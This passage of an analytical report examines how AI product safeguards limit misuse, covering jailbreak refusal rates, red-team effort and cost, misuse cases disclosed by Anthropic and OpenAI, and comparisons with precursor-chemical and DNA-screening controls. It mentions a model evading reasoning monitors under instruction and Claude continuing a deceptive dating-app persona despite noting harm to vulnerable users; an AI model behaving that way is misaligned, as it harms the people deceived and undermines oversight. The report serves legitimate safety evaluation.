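4. Automated systems, and sometimes people, review suspicious accounts. OpenAI can then restrict, suspend or ban them.

The public version is not supposed to help with using AI agents to search for software flaws on a large scale, or with combining several exploits into one attack. Vetted security workers can get more help through Daybreak Blue, a trusted access program. In biology, OpenAI limits help with troubleshooting failed experiments on respiratory viruses and with improving methods for growing or modifying toxins.

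The difference between the two kinds of access is large. OpenAI measured how often each completed tasks that defenders might legitimately need:

| Task | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% | 5% | 90% |
| Attacking a system to test its defences | 7.4% | 76.9% | 8% | 66% |

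These figures support the premise that safeguards change how much help people get. Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, yet a member of the public who asks it for an exploit is less likely to get one. But OpenAI designed these tests to check whether safeguards obstruct defenders, so they don't show how well the public version resists deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards.

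OpenAI also had to guard against Astra causing harm without a malicious user. It added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when testers instruct it to. This is mainly a concern about misalignment, and the safeguards against malicious users don't depend on the monitor.

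### Is a 91.5% refusal rate high or low?

In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by nearly four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

Part of that improvement may come from the choice of prompts. According to the system card, AI attackers wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. The prompts are also much harder than ordinary harmful requests, so 8.5% is not an estimate of the share of real attackers who succeed.

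A 91.5% refusal rate would be low if it were the only barrier. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts and an 83% chance in twenty.

OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards in the product, so the model's refusal rate doesn't show how well the product resists misuse. If the classifiers stopped a hypothetical 95% of harmful answers and failed independently of the model's refusals, about 0.4% of the requests would get through, and an attacker with twenty tries would have an 8% chance of at least one success. If the classifiers instead missed half of what got past the model, 4.25% would get through, and the attacker's chance would rise to 58% with the same refusal rate.

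In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to try to make the two safeguards fail independently. But it also reports their results separately, so readers can't tell how often both fail on the same request.

Tests of the whole product are more informative. OpenAI had testers attack Astra with its safeguards in place, and the testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploit on OpenAI's benchmark. But searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

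Four private testing firms, which could see which layer had blocked a request, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help, and OpenAI then considered how much the jailbreak degraded the model's performance, so the firms may have found lesser bypasses. Their result is still better evidence about the product than the refusal rate is, because their attacks had to get past all the layers.

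### What outsiders can check about Astra

Anyone with an account can ask Astra for an exploit and see whether it refuses. Researchers can run public benchmarks on the version they have access to. When the makers of the affected browser and operating system publish their fixes, outsiders may be able to judge how serious Astra's discoveries were. For now, OpenAI is withholding the names of the products because the products may still be vulnerable.

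Outsiders can't repeat the tests that led to the Critical rating because the public doesn't have access to Astra without its safeguards. They also can't check the jailbreak figures without the prompts. Nor can they check the work of the four testing firms, which the system card doesn't name when it reports their results.

The judgement that the risk is low enough is the hardest part to check. OpenAI drew on an internal Safeguards Report, which the public system card only summarises, partly because the full details could help attackers. Outsiders can read which attacks OpenAI considered, such as a self-spreading exploit or a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars, but the public summary does not estimate how likely any of them remains while Astra is on sale.

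## What do tests and misuse records show about products in use?

Testers can measure how well a product withstands misuse by sending the same requests to one model behind different safeguards and counting the refusals. They know how many requests they sent, so they can calculate a refusal rate, but they are only standing in for attackers. Companies can also search their own records for real misuse and publish what they find. These reports describe real attackers, but nobody knows how many others the companies missed.

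### The same model with its safeguards on and off

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides the most direct comparison so far. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 26 October and 13 November 2026, just before its public release. OpenAI supplied several versions with the same underlying model. One had no biological safeguards, another could still refuse but had its biology classifiers switched off, and others had the full safeguards planned for the public product. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

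SecureBio measured knowledge with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about virology research and laboratory work. The version without classifiers scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The four versions on SecureBio's chart all scored between about 59% and 62%. These scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure the model's knowledge, not what a customer could have learned from it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher on this test than GPT-6 Astra but lower on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability.

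SecureBio also set a hazardous task, in which an AI agent tries to get past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The version without safeguards scored 69.8% on it. The versions differed greatly in how often they refused:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
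| Full safeguards (three versions) | 100% |

These results support judging the product. The virology scores were nearly the same whichever safeguards were on, so a regulator who saw only the 61% could not have told the versions apart. But a person who asked for help with the screening task would have met no refusals from one version and only refusals from another.

The early version without classifiers also shows the risk of judging the product alone. Earlier models that SecureBio had tested before release refused every request on this task, even with the classifiers off. GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none. Customers would not have noticed, because the classifiers blocked every request before the model's own refusals mattered. A test of the complete product would have shown 100% of requests blocked both before and after the problem was fixed.

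SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI sent updated versions a week later. If nobody had tested the model apart from its classifiers, the product could have gone on sale with one working layer of protection on this task instead of two. If an attacker could disguise requests so that the classifiers missed 1 in 100, the early model would have helped with nearly all of the missed requests, while the updated one would probably have refused many. SecureBio adds that a developer may switch the classifiers off for trusted users, which leaves the model's own refusals as the main remaining barrier.

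A 100% refusal rate on one task doesn't show that the product would withstand someone who keeps trying new jailbreaks. But SecureBio found the missing layer by comparing the model and the product on the same task, whereas OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra came from testing the model alone. Developers who want to rely on layered safeguards need both kinds of test.

Refusal rates also vary between products. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's earlier model refused 66% of high-risk biology questions and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore very convenient for legitimate biologists, but it answered about a third of the questions it should have refused.

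Testing a model with its safeguards disabled shows how much ability the safeguards have to block, but the results can easily be mistaken for results about the product. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on attacks by OpenAI's models against a simulated company network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted weakness. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. But the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public version would do.

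### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

The AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts need to break a product's safeguards. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier, but only for certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

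In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the team that carries out these attacks, describes a comparison in which testers needed five hours to get forbidden biological help but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Developers had evidently put more work into the biological safeguards. Calling a product "hard to jailbreak" therefore means little without specifying the kind of harm.

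Davies also found that differences in models' capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. He attributes the improvements in resistance to engineering effort, not to the models' greater intelligence. This is some of the best evidence for assessing products separately from models, because it shows that capability tests provide very little information about safeguards.

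The testers have still defeated every system they have tried. In May 2026 they took about six hours to get hacking advice from the then-newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The security vendor Penligent reports that, before the launch of GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours.

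The uplift model needs measurements like these, but they come from experts whose job is to break AI products. A novice would probably take much longer, unless someone had already published a working jailbreak.

The cost of developing an attack varies between products even more than the hours it takes, and an attacker can choose whichever sufficiently capable product is cheapest to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in July 2026 its testers needed only $58 to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that got harmful information in every field they tested. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, about 240 times as much.

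A failed search also doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists. Someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The leaderboard's result is better read as an estimate of how expensive the search would be than as a finding that the product is secure.

### What Anthropic caught

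The fullest public record of real misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Published in September, it covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. Some of them did a great deal of harm or operated on a very large scale:

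- A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. At a technology authority in North Africa, it stole more than 300,000 national identity records.
- Criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work.
- A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented people talked to at least 25,000 users.
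- Since February, seven Chinese AI companies had collected Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in the campaign it attributes to Alibaba, between May and July alone.

There were also six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the Yemeni case, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic later banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that it could still run without Claude.

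These cases confirm that people can get substantial help from a deployed product, so refusals, classifiers and account bans don't guarantee that a product is safe from misuse. The cases don't show that these safeguards are useless, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without them.

The dating apps are also a real example of the context problem Narayanan and Kapoor described. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation showed that the studio was deceiving people for money. In Anthropic's sample, Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange. In a few exchanges, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but continued.

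Except in one distillation case, the misuse did not involve Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, and the record is consistent with that. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the nine-month period, so attackers had less time to learn how to misuse it and Anthropic had less time to notice any misuse.

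### Five biology cases

Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons. It describes five cases without naming the institutions or countries. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It was concerned because their research could have medical or military uses, and because they had concealed who or where they were.

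In one case, the classifiers blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's developer also began sending sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, so the researchers could still get help that Claude's safeguards blocked.

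Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning bird flu experiments. All the messages went to two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on its stronger models block this work. Anthropic judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a more capable model could have given. Of the recorded cases, this one comes closest to showing, with a real user, that misuse risk depends on the deployed product's safeguards as well as the model's capabilities.

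In the other three cases, the safeguards did much less. In about an hour, one user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely without interruption. The classifiers were designed to stop novices from making known biological weapons, but this was new research that could lead to either painkillers or poisons.

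Anthropic concludes from these cases that classifiers work well on the subjects they were built to restrict but cannot identify the purpose of advanced research. It now thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. This is still a judgement about products, but it gives more weight to who the user is than to what they ask.

### Two readings of the same report

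In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's work on global biological policy, says the risks are manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards and detection. People are clearly trying to misuse advanced AI, he writes, but Anthropic detected and disrupted the cases it described and used them to improve its safeguards. He also praises Anthropic for publishing evidence in a debate that too often relies on hypotheticals.

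Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who read the report before its release, was more alarmed. He called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

Weber and Stiefel both go further than the evidence. Weber treats the researchers as weapons developers, while Anthropic says only that their work could support such weapons and that it doesn't take the cases as a sign of an imminent threat. Stiefel is right that the company disrupted every case it described, but the report includes only operations that Anthropic found and disrupted, not any it never noticed, so its record of disrupting them all doesn't show how often monitoring succeeds. Anthropic also counts the platform whose operator was back within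 days as disrupted.

Stiefel's more modest point holds up better. Anthropic's cases show that some scientists in sensitive fields will make the effort to get around a company's restrictions to use its AI, which someone could still have disputed before September 2026.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's most recent comparable report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), is much narrower. It describes two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under invented authors' names. The Russian operation ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, a rating it had not given to any operation it had previously disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind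 "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to create material for the campaign. OpenAI could therefore learn about the operation from its account records even though ChatGPT apparently contributed little to the propaganda. The operators claimed success in their reports, but they had reason to exaggerate to a superior.

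OpenAI had published two other reports on influence operations since the spring. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts, both probably Chinese, that the company banned. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an elaborate campaign that seems to have reached only small audiences. OpenAI's last collection of varied cases, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), covers scams as well as influence operations.

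Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals can't be compared because the companies choose different cases to publish. Anthropic described five biology cases, while OpenAI's reports from June, August and October described none. OpenAI may have found similar cases on ChatGPT and kept them private, looked less closely, or had none.

OpenAI and Anthropic do agree that attackers use more than one product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. In the case of the dating apps, Anthropic found that other companies' models made the pictures and suggested replies. Each company sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own product, so neither can measure the full harm or how much its safeguards reduced it.

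### The missing denominator

To measure how well its monitoring works, a company would have to divide the misuse it caught by all the misuse that took place. Published reports include some of the misuse that companies caught but give no figure for the total. Suppose the five biology cases were everything Anthropic had found. The published record would look the same whether its monitoring catches half of such cases, which would mean there were about ten, or 1 in 50, which would mean there were about 250.

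The published cases aren't a representative sample either. Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. According to its *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through automated tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Anyone careful enough to escape all four won't appear in the published cases. Anthropic also can't search the past messages of customers whose data it doesn't keep.

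For the same reason, an increase in reported cases doesn't show that misuse is increasing. Anthropic's published biology cases went from none to five the day it released the report. Misuse may also have grown over those months, but readers can't tell from the count whether the increase reflects more misuse, better detection, or a new willingness to publish.

One of Anthropic's figures comes closer to what is needed because it lets readers compare the dangerous-looking cases with other research. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both peaceful and harmful use. But the search covered only activity that Anthropic had already connected to those institutions, so the figure leaves out anyone who hid the connection.

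Companies could estimate the missing number in other ways, such as having testers behave like attackers on accounts the monitoring team doesn't know about, then recording what share the team catches and how quickly. If the team caught 30 of 100 such accounts and the testers behaved realistically, that would suggest many real attackers go unnoticed too.

Another method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. Suppose automated tools find 20 accounts engaged in serious misuse, outside tips lead to 15, and 10 accounts are found both ways. The tools found 10 of the 15 accounts identified by tips, so they probably find about two thirds of all such accounts. That suggests a total of 30, of which the company has found 25. The estimate is too low if the same careful users evade both the tools and the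 tips.

### Why a year without a catastrophe proves little

There is no public evidence that anyone has caused mass deaths with a biological weapon made with an AI's help. This might mean that the safeguards work or that the danger was never serious, but how strongly it supports either view depends on how many people have tried.

Suppose each serious attempt has a 2% chance of success with an unsafeguarded model and a 0.5% chance with a well-defended product. If five people try in a year, the chance that none succeeds is about 90% without safeguards and 98% with them. A year without a catastrophe is likely either way, so it is almost no evidence of whether the safeguards work. If 100 people try, the chances are 13% and 61%, and a year without a catastrophe is fairly good evidence that the safeguards work.

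A very dangerous product could also produce five failures in five attempts. If each attempt had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about 5% of the time. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, an analyst using the same 5% standard could rule out any success rate above about 3%. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the analyst knows the total number of attempts, which is the missing denominator.

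Time is also a problem, because a biological project may take months or years and the most capable models have been on sale only since the summer of 2026. Someone who started a project with their help in July might still be working on it in December.

Misuse records are more informative about cyberattacks and fraud, where they show real victims and stolen data, because many people attempt these crimes and the damage appears quickly. We can't infer from those losses how well biological safeguards work, because developers have built those safeguards more carefully and far fewer people have tried to defeat them. For rare and catastrophic harms, a developer has to rely mainly on tests of the product and of each layer behind it, because waiting for enough real attempts would risk one of them succeeding.

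## Does the comparison with regulated dual-use goods hold?

Farmers, chemists and biologists all work with things that could help someone kill people. Governments ban few of these *dual-use goods*, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. More often they control who can buy them, in what form and under what supervision, and judge the danger with those controls in place. Concentrated hydrogen peroxide can be used in a bomb whoever owns it, but it poses less risk in a country that allows sales only to vetted buyers than in one that lets anyone buy it. By analogy, a government could let a company offer a dangerous model if the controls around it were good enough.

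Some writers on AI already borrow from other regulated fields. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, for instance, models its identity checks on those of banks. NIST's draft guidance for AI developers concerns "dual-use foundation models", and its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes synthetic DNA technology as having dual-use potential. But a shared term doesn't show that similar controls would work equally well for both technologies. Judging that requires knowing how the controls operate and what happened when governments tried them.

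### Explosives, cold medicine and synthetic DNA

Some chemicals with everyday uses are also ingredients of homemade explosives. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) restricts nine of them. Anyone can buy hydrogen peroxide at concentrations up to 12%. Between 12% and 35%, a member of the public needs a licence, which some countries may not issue. Above 35%, only people who need it for their work can buy it. Lawmakers setting these limits considered whether a weaker form would still serve its legitimate uses while being much less likely to end up in a bomb.

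The licensing authority has to consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. A licence lasts three years at most, and the authority can revoke it. The seller checks the buyer's identity and licence at every sale and records the amount on the licence. Business customers must say what they will use the chemical for, and the seller considers whether that fits their trade. Sellers keep these details for 18 months. If they judge a purchase suspicious, for instance because the customer can't plausibly explain the intended use, they must report it within 24 hours.

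The public can't get a licence for the stronger form of five of the nine chemicals. According to the regulation, people outside the relevant trades have no legitimate use for some of these at high concentrations. So the EU doesn't always accept controls in place of a ban. It considers how dangerous the substance is and how much the public would lose without it, then decides which controls, if any, would make sales acceptable.

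The United States restricts sales of many cold medicines because they contain pseudoephedrine, which can be used to make methamphetamine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicines behind a counter or in a locked cabinet, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). Most of these states also required identification, and 24 required a logbook to stop customers from getting round the limit with repeat purchases. Federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006. Oregon and Mississippi later went further and required a prescription.

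Laboratories can order synthetic DNA online or make it with a benchtop machine. On 5 November 2026, the US government published a policy that for the first time requires scientists it funds to buy both the DNA and the machines from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers' identities and check orders for dangerous sequences, steps that were previously voluntary. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) in *China Science Daily*.

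The parts of these regimes correspond roughly to the safeguards on an AI product:

| Control | Explosives precursors (EU) | Cold medicines (US) | Synthetic DNA (US) | AI product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker form or smaller amount | Diluted chemicals | Limits on each purchase | No close equivalent | A weaker model answers flagged requests |
| Vetted buyer | Licence or proof of professional need | Identification, or a prescription in some states | Customer checks | Identity checks and trusted access |
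| Monitoring | Sales records and reports of suspicious purchases | Logbooks | Screening of each order | Classifiers and account reviews |
| Withdrawal | Revoked licences | No close equivalent | Voluntary trade-ins of old machines | Account bans or suspension of the product |

DNA screening is the closest match, because the supplier checks what is being ordered as well as who is ordering it. But Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that the US policy requires screening only for sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so someone could divide an order into short pieces and spread it over several suppliers. Users of AI products can split up a harmful task in much the same way.

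### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

The best evidence on whether such controls work comes from illegal drugs, because addiction and overdoses are common enough for researchers to count. In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine's ingredients, partly by closing companies that diverted them to illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed:

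| Measure | Change after the disruption | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
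| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The benefit was temporary but large. If hospital admissions halved at once and then rose steadily back to their earlier level over 18 months, the country avoided about four and a half months' worth of admissions. Comparing only the figures from before and after those 18 months would show no effect from the operation.

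Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients. In a passage quoted in the blog post *It's hard to change a market*, they warned that the success might be hard to repeat with drugs such as cocaine and heroin, whose supply is less centralised.

It is also hard to tell which measure caused the shortage. A federal law tightening controls on ephedrine, another ingredient, took effect in August 1995. James K. Cunningham's research team attributed a similar collapse to that law, with purity falling by about 68 percentage points and hospital admissions in California by 48%. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, a review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), counts the law and the company closures as two separate successes. The studies of the two measures were probably measuring much the same event.

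### How the drug makers adapted

Methamphetamine producers had been adapting since the first controls. A 1988 law regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets, so producers turned to tablets. In April 1994 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began requiring records of ephedrine tablet sales. DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* describes a "dramatic change" soon afterwards in the ingredients producers chose. By 1996 they were buying pseudoephedrine tablets from ordinary shops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*. A law passed that year restricted such products but exempted blister packs, and a 2000 law kept the exemption.

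The DEA had to track substitute ingredients as well as suppliers. The Office of Justice Programs' *Methamphetamine precursor chemical control 1990s* describes how the agency closed companies that knowingly sold to traffickers and worked with the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments to cut off shipments from abroad, while traffickers found replacement ingredients and diverted supplies from other distributors.

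The restrictions on cold medicines eventually closed the loophole for shop sales. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Having fewer laboratories was a benefit in itself, because they produce toxic waste. But the researchers found no increase in the drug's price and no change in consumption. Users could apparently get methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at around the same time.

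A later study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues include in their review, estimated that the controls raised domestic production costs by 114% to 190%, but that the switch to Mexican methamphetamine removed 62% to 83% of the effect on prices.

The fall in the number of laboratories reflected domestic production accurately, but it was a poor measure of how much methamphetamine people took. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by counting only the requests its own product refuses, because a refused user can switch to another company's model. The developer of one biology platform did this when Anthropic blocked its requests.

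Displacement can also change who supplies the market. The Czech Republic restricted methamphetamine ingredients in 2009, when small producers made most of the drug. In *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, Petruželka and Barták (2020) found that neither arrests nor non-fatal poisonings fell, but organised crime became more involved.

### Which controls worked

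Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies covering 37 interventions, and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Both company closures worked, as did 5 of the 10 interventions aimed at wholesale trade, but only 7 of the 25 aimed at shops did. Some of those seven reduced the number of laboratories but didn't affect the price of the drug. Most of the failures occurred because the rules covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers, or left suppliers another source.

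The effects of a few controls seem to have lasted much longer than the 1995 shortage. After the United States restricted potassium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine, production and exports of a direct substitute surged. The United States restricted the substitute too in 2006. The price of cocaine then doubled, and the number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery over the next several years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine producers find it harder than methamphetamine producers to change ingredients or move. If so, controls work for longer when a government also restricts the obvious substitute.

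That result comes mainly from Cunningham's team. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, examined 12 of the team's studies and found that similar rules had uneven effects and that the researchers had disregarded other explanations for sudden market changes. The later review proposes checking the cocaine result against data from other countries that get their cocaine from South America. If the US rule disrupted production, prices and use should have changed there too.

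Most of the studies also treat each regulation as a single measure, although it may combine storage rules, record-keeping and checks on buyers, and none examines enforcement in depth. They therefore can't show which part was effective, or whether the same rule would have succeeded with fewer inspectors. An AI developer who copies the customer checks and logs of a successful regime could miss whatever made it work.

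The record on explosives is also mixed. The European Union credits its 2013 regulation with helping to reduce the threat, but concluded that it had not adequately prevented criminals from getting the chemicals. Lawmakers responded with the 2019 regulation, which tightened the limits on licences and the duties on sellers instead of banning every ingredient.

### Does DNA screening work?

Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to evaluate DNA screening by counting them, but they can test whether suppliers' software recognises dangerous orders. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft reports one such test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). It used fragments of DNA coding for proteins of concern that AI had redesigned to look different. Of the four tools tested, all recently updated to be more resistant to AI, two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides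 without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

These results are encouraging about the software, but suppliers also have to use it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes goals that the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio has proposed for 2030. The goals include getting more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, getting 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and keeping attackers from easily learning which suppliers might let an order through. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so even 80% coverage would prevent much less than 80% of determined attempts if the other 20% were easy to find.

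The November policy also has gaps. It covers only federally funded researchers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* calls on Congress to extend it to everyone else. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only within the United States and only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to take back old ones. She also says that people can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it. The policy's reach may still grow, because suppliers abroad want American customers. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US market requirements could spread screening worldwide without an international agreement.

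AI can also weaken the controls it is being compared with. Without its biological safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored well on SecureBio's test of getting past DNA screening, so product safeguards also help protect the screening. But the two barriers may fail together, because an attacker who gets past those safeguards may also have a better chance of getting past the DNA supplier.

### Where AI is harder to control

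Mistakes in vetting customers are more serious for AI than for restricted chemicals, because chemicals get used up and information doesn't. A licensed buyer who secretly resells a chemical can supply only as much as they bought, but a vetted AI user who finds a jailbreak or obtains a dangerous answer, such as a working exploit, can share it with anyone with almost no effort.

Attackers can also automate their attempts. The testers who tried to get an exploit from Fable 5.1 averaged about one request every 41 seconds, far faster than anyone could visit pharmacies. A limit on each account works much like a pharmacy logbook, but only if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

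Chemical rules are also easier to write. A seller can measure whether a hydrogen peroxide solution is above 12%, and the same threshold applies to every bottle. No comparable measurement exists for how dangerous an answer about virology is, so a classifier may have to rely on cues such as the stated aim of the research.

The harms also scale differently. When less methamphetamine is available, fewer people go to hospital, so a control that stops half the supply can prevent a large share of the damage. Fraud is similar. But a single successful attack with a pathogen that spreads between people could be catastrophic. Halving that risk for 18 months would still be worthwhile, but a government that accepted the remaining risk from methamphetamine might reasonably refuse to accept a similar remaining risk of a pandemic.

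### Where AI is easier to control

A chemical seller sees the purchase and hears the customer's explanation, but doesn't see what happens next. The EU keeps sales records partly because someone might make a bomb long after buying the ingredients. An AI company can examine each request as it arrives, and it can often see the project develop over weeks. It has this advantage only if it runs the model itself and keeps the data.

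AI companies can also change their controls faster than regulators can. If bomb-makers switch to a new chemical, the European Commission can add it to the list of substances whose suspicious sales must be reported, but the European Parliament and the member states normally have two months to object, though there is a faster procedure for emergencies. An AI developer could update its safeguards daily, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. In practice, changes can take longer. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier 19 days after its suspension, though that delay also depended on the government. Even daily updates would not fix a jailbreak that attackers are keeping secret.

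The clearest advantage of a deployed AI product over these goods is that its provider can withdraw it. When the EU's stricter rules began to apply in February 2021, people who had legally bought the stronger chemicals could keep and use them for another year. The owner of an old DNA machine can also keep using it. Anthropic, by contrast, suspended Fable 5 for all its customers at once. That stopped new answers, though people kept the ones they had already saved.

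The attackers may also be less persistent than drug producers. A methamphetamine producer has a business to protect and earns money by finding a new ingredient. Someone planning a biological attack has no such income and may give up after a few refusals or failed orders. Esvelt hopes that wider DNA screening will make attacks harder for skilled people working alone. The comparison with drugs therefore probably understates how well controls could work against lone attackers. It fits cybercriminals better, because they too can treat the cost of a new jailbreak as a business expense.

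### How much weight the analogy can bear

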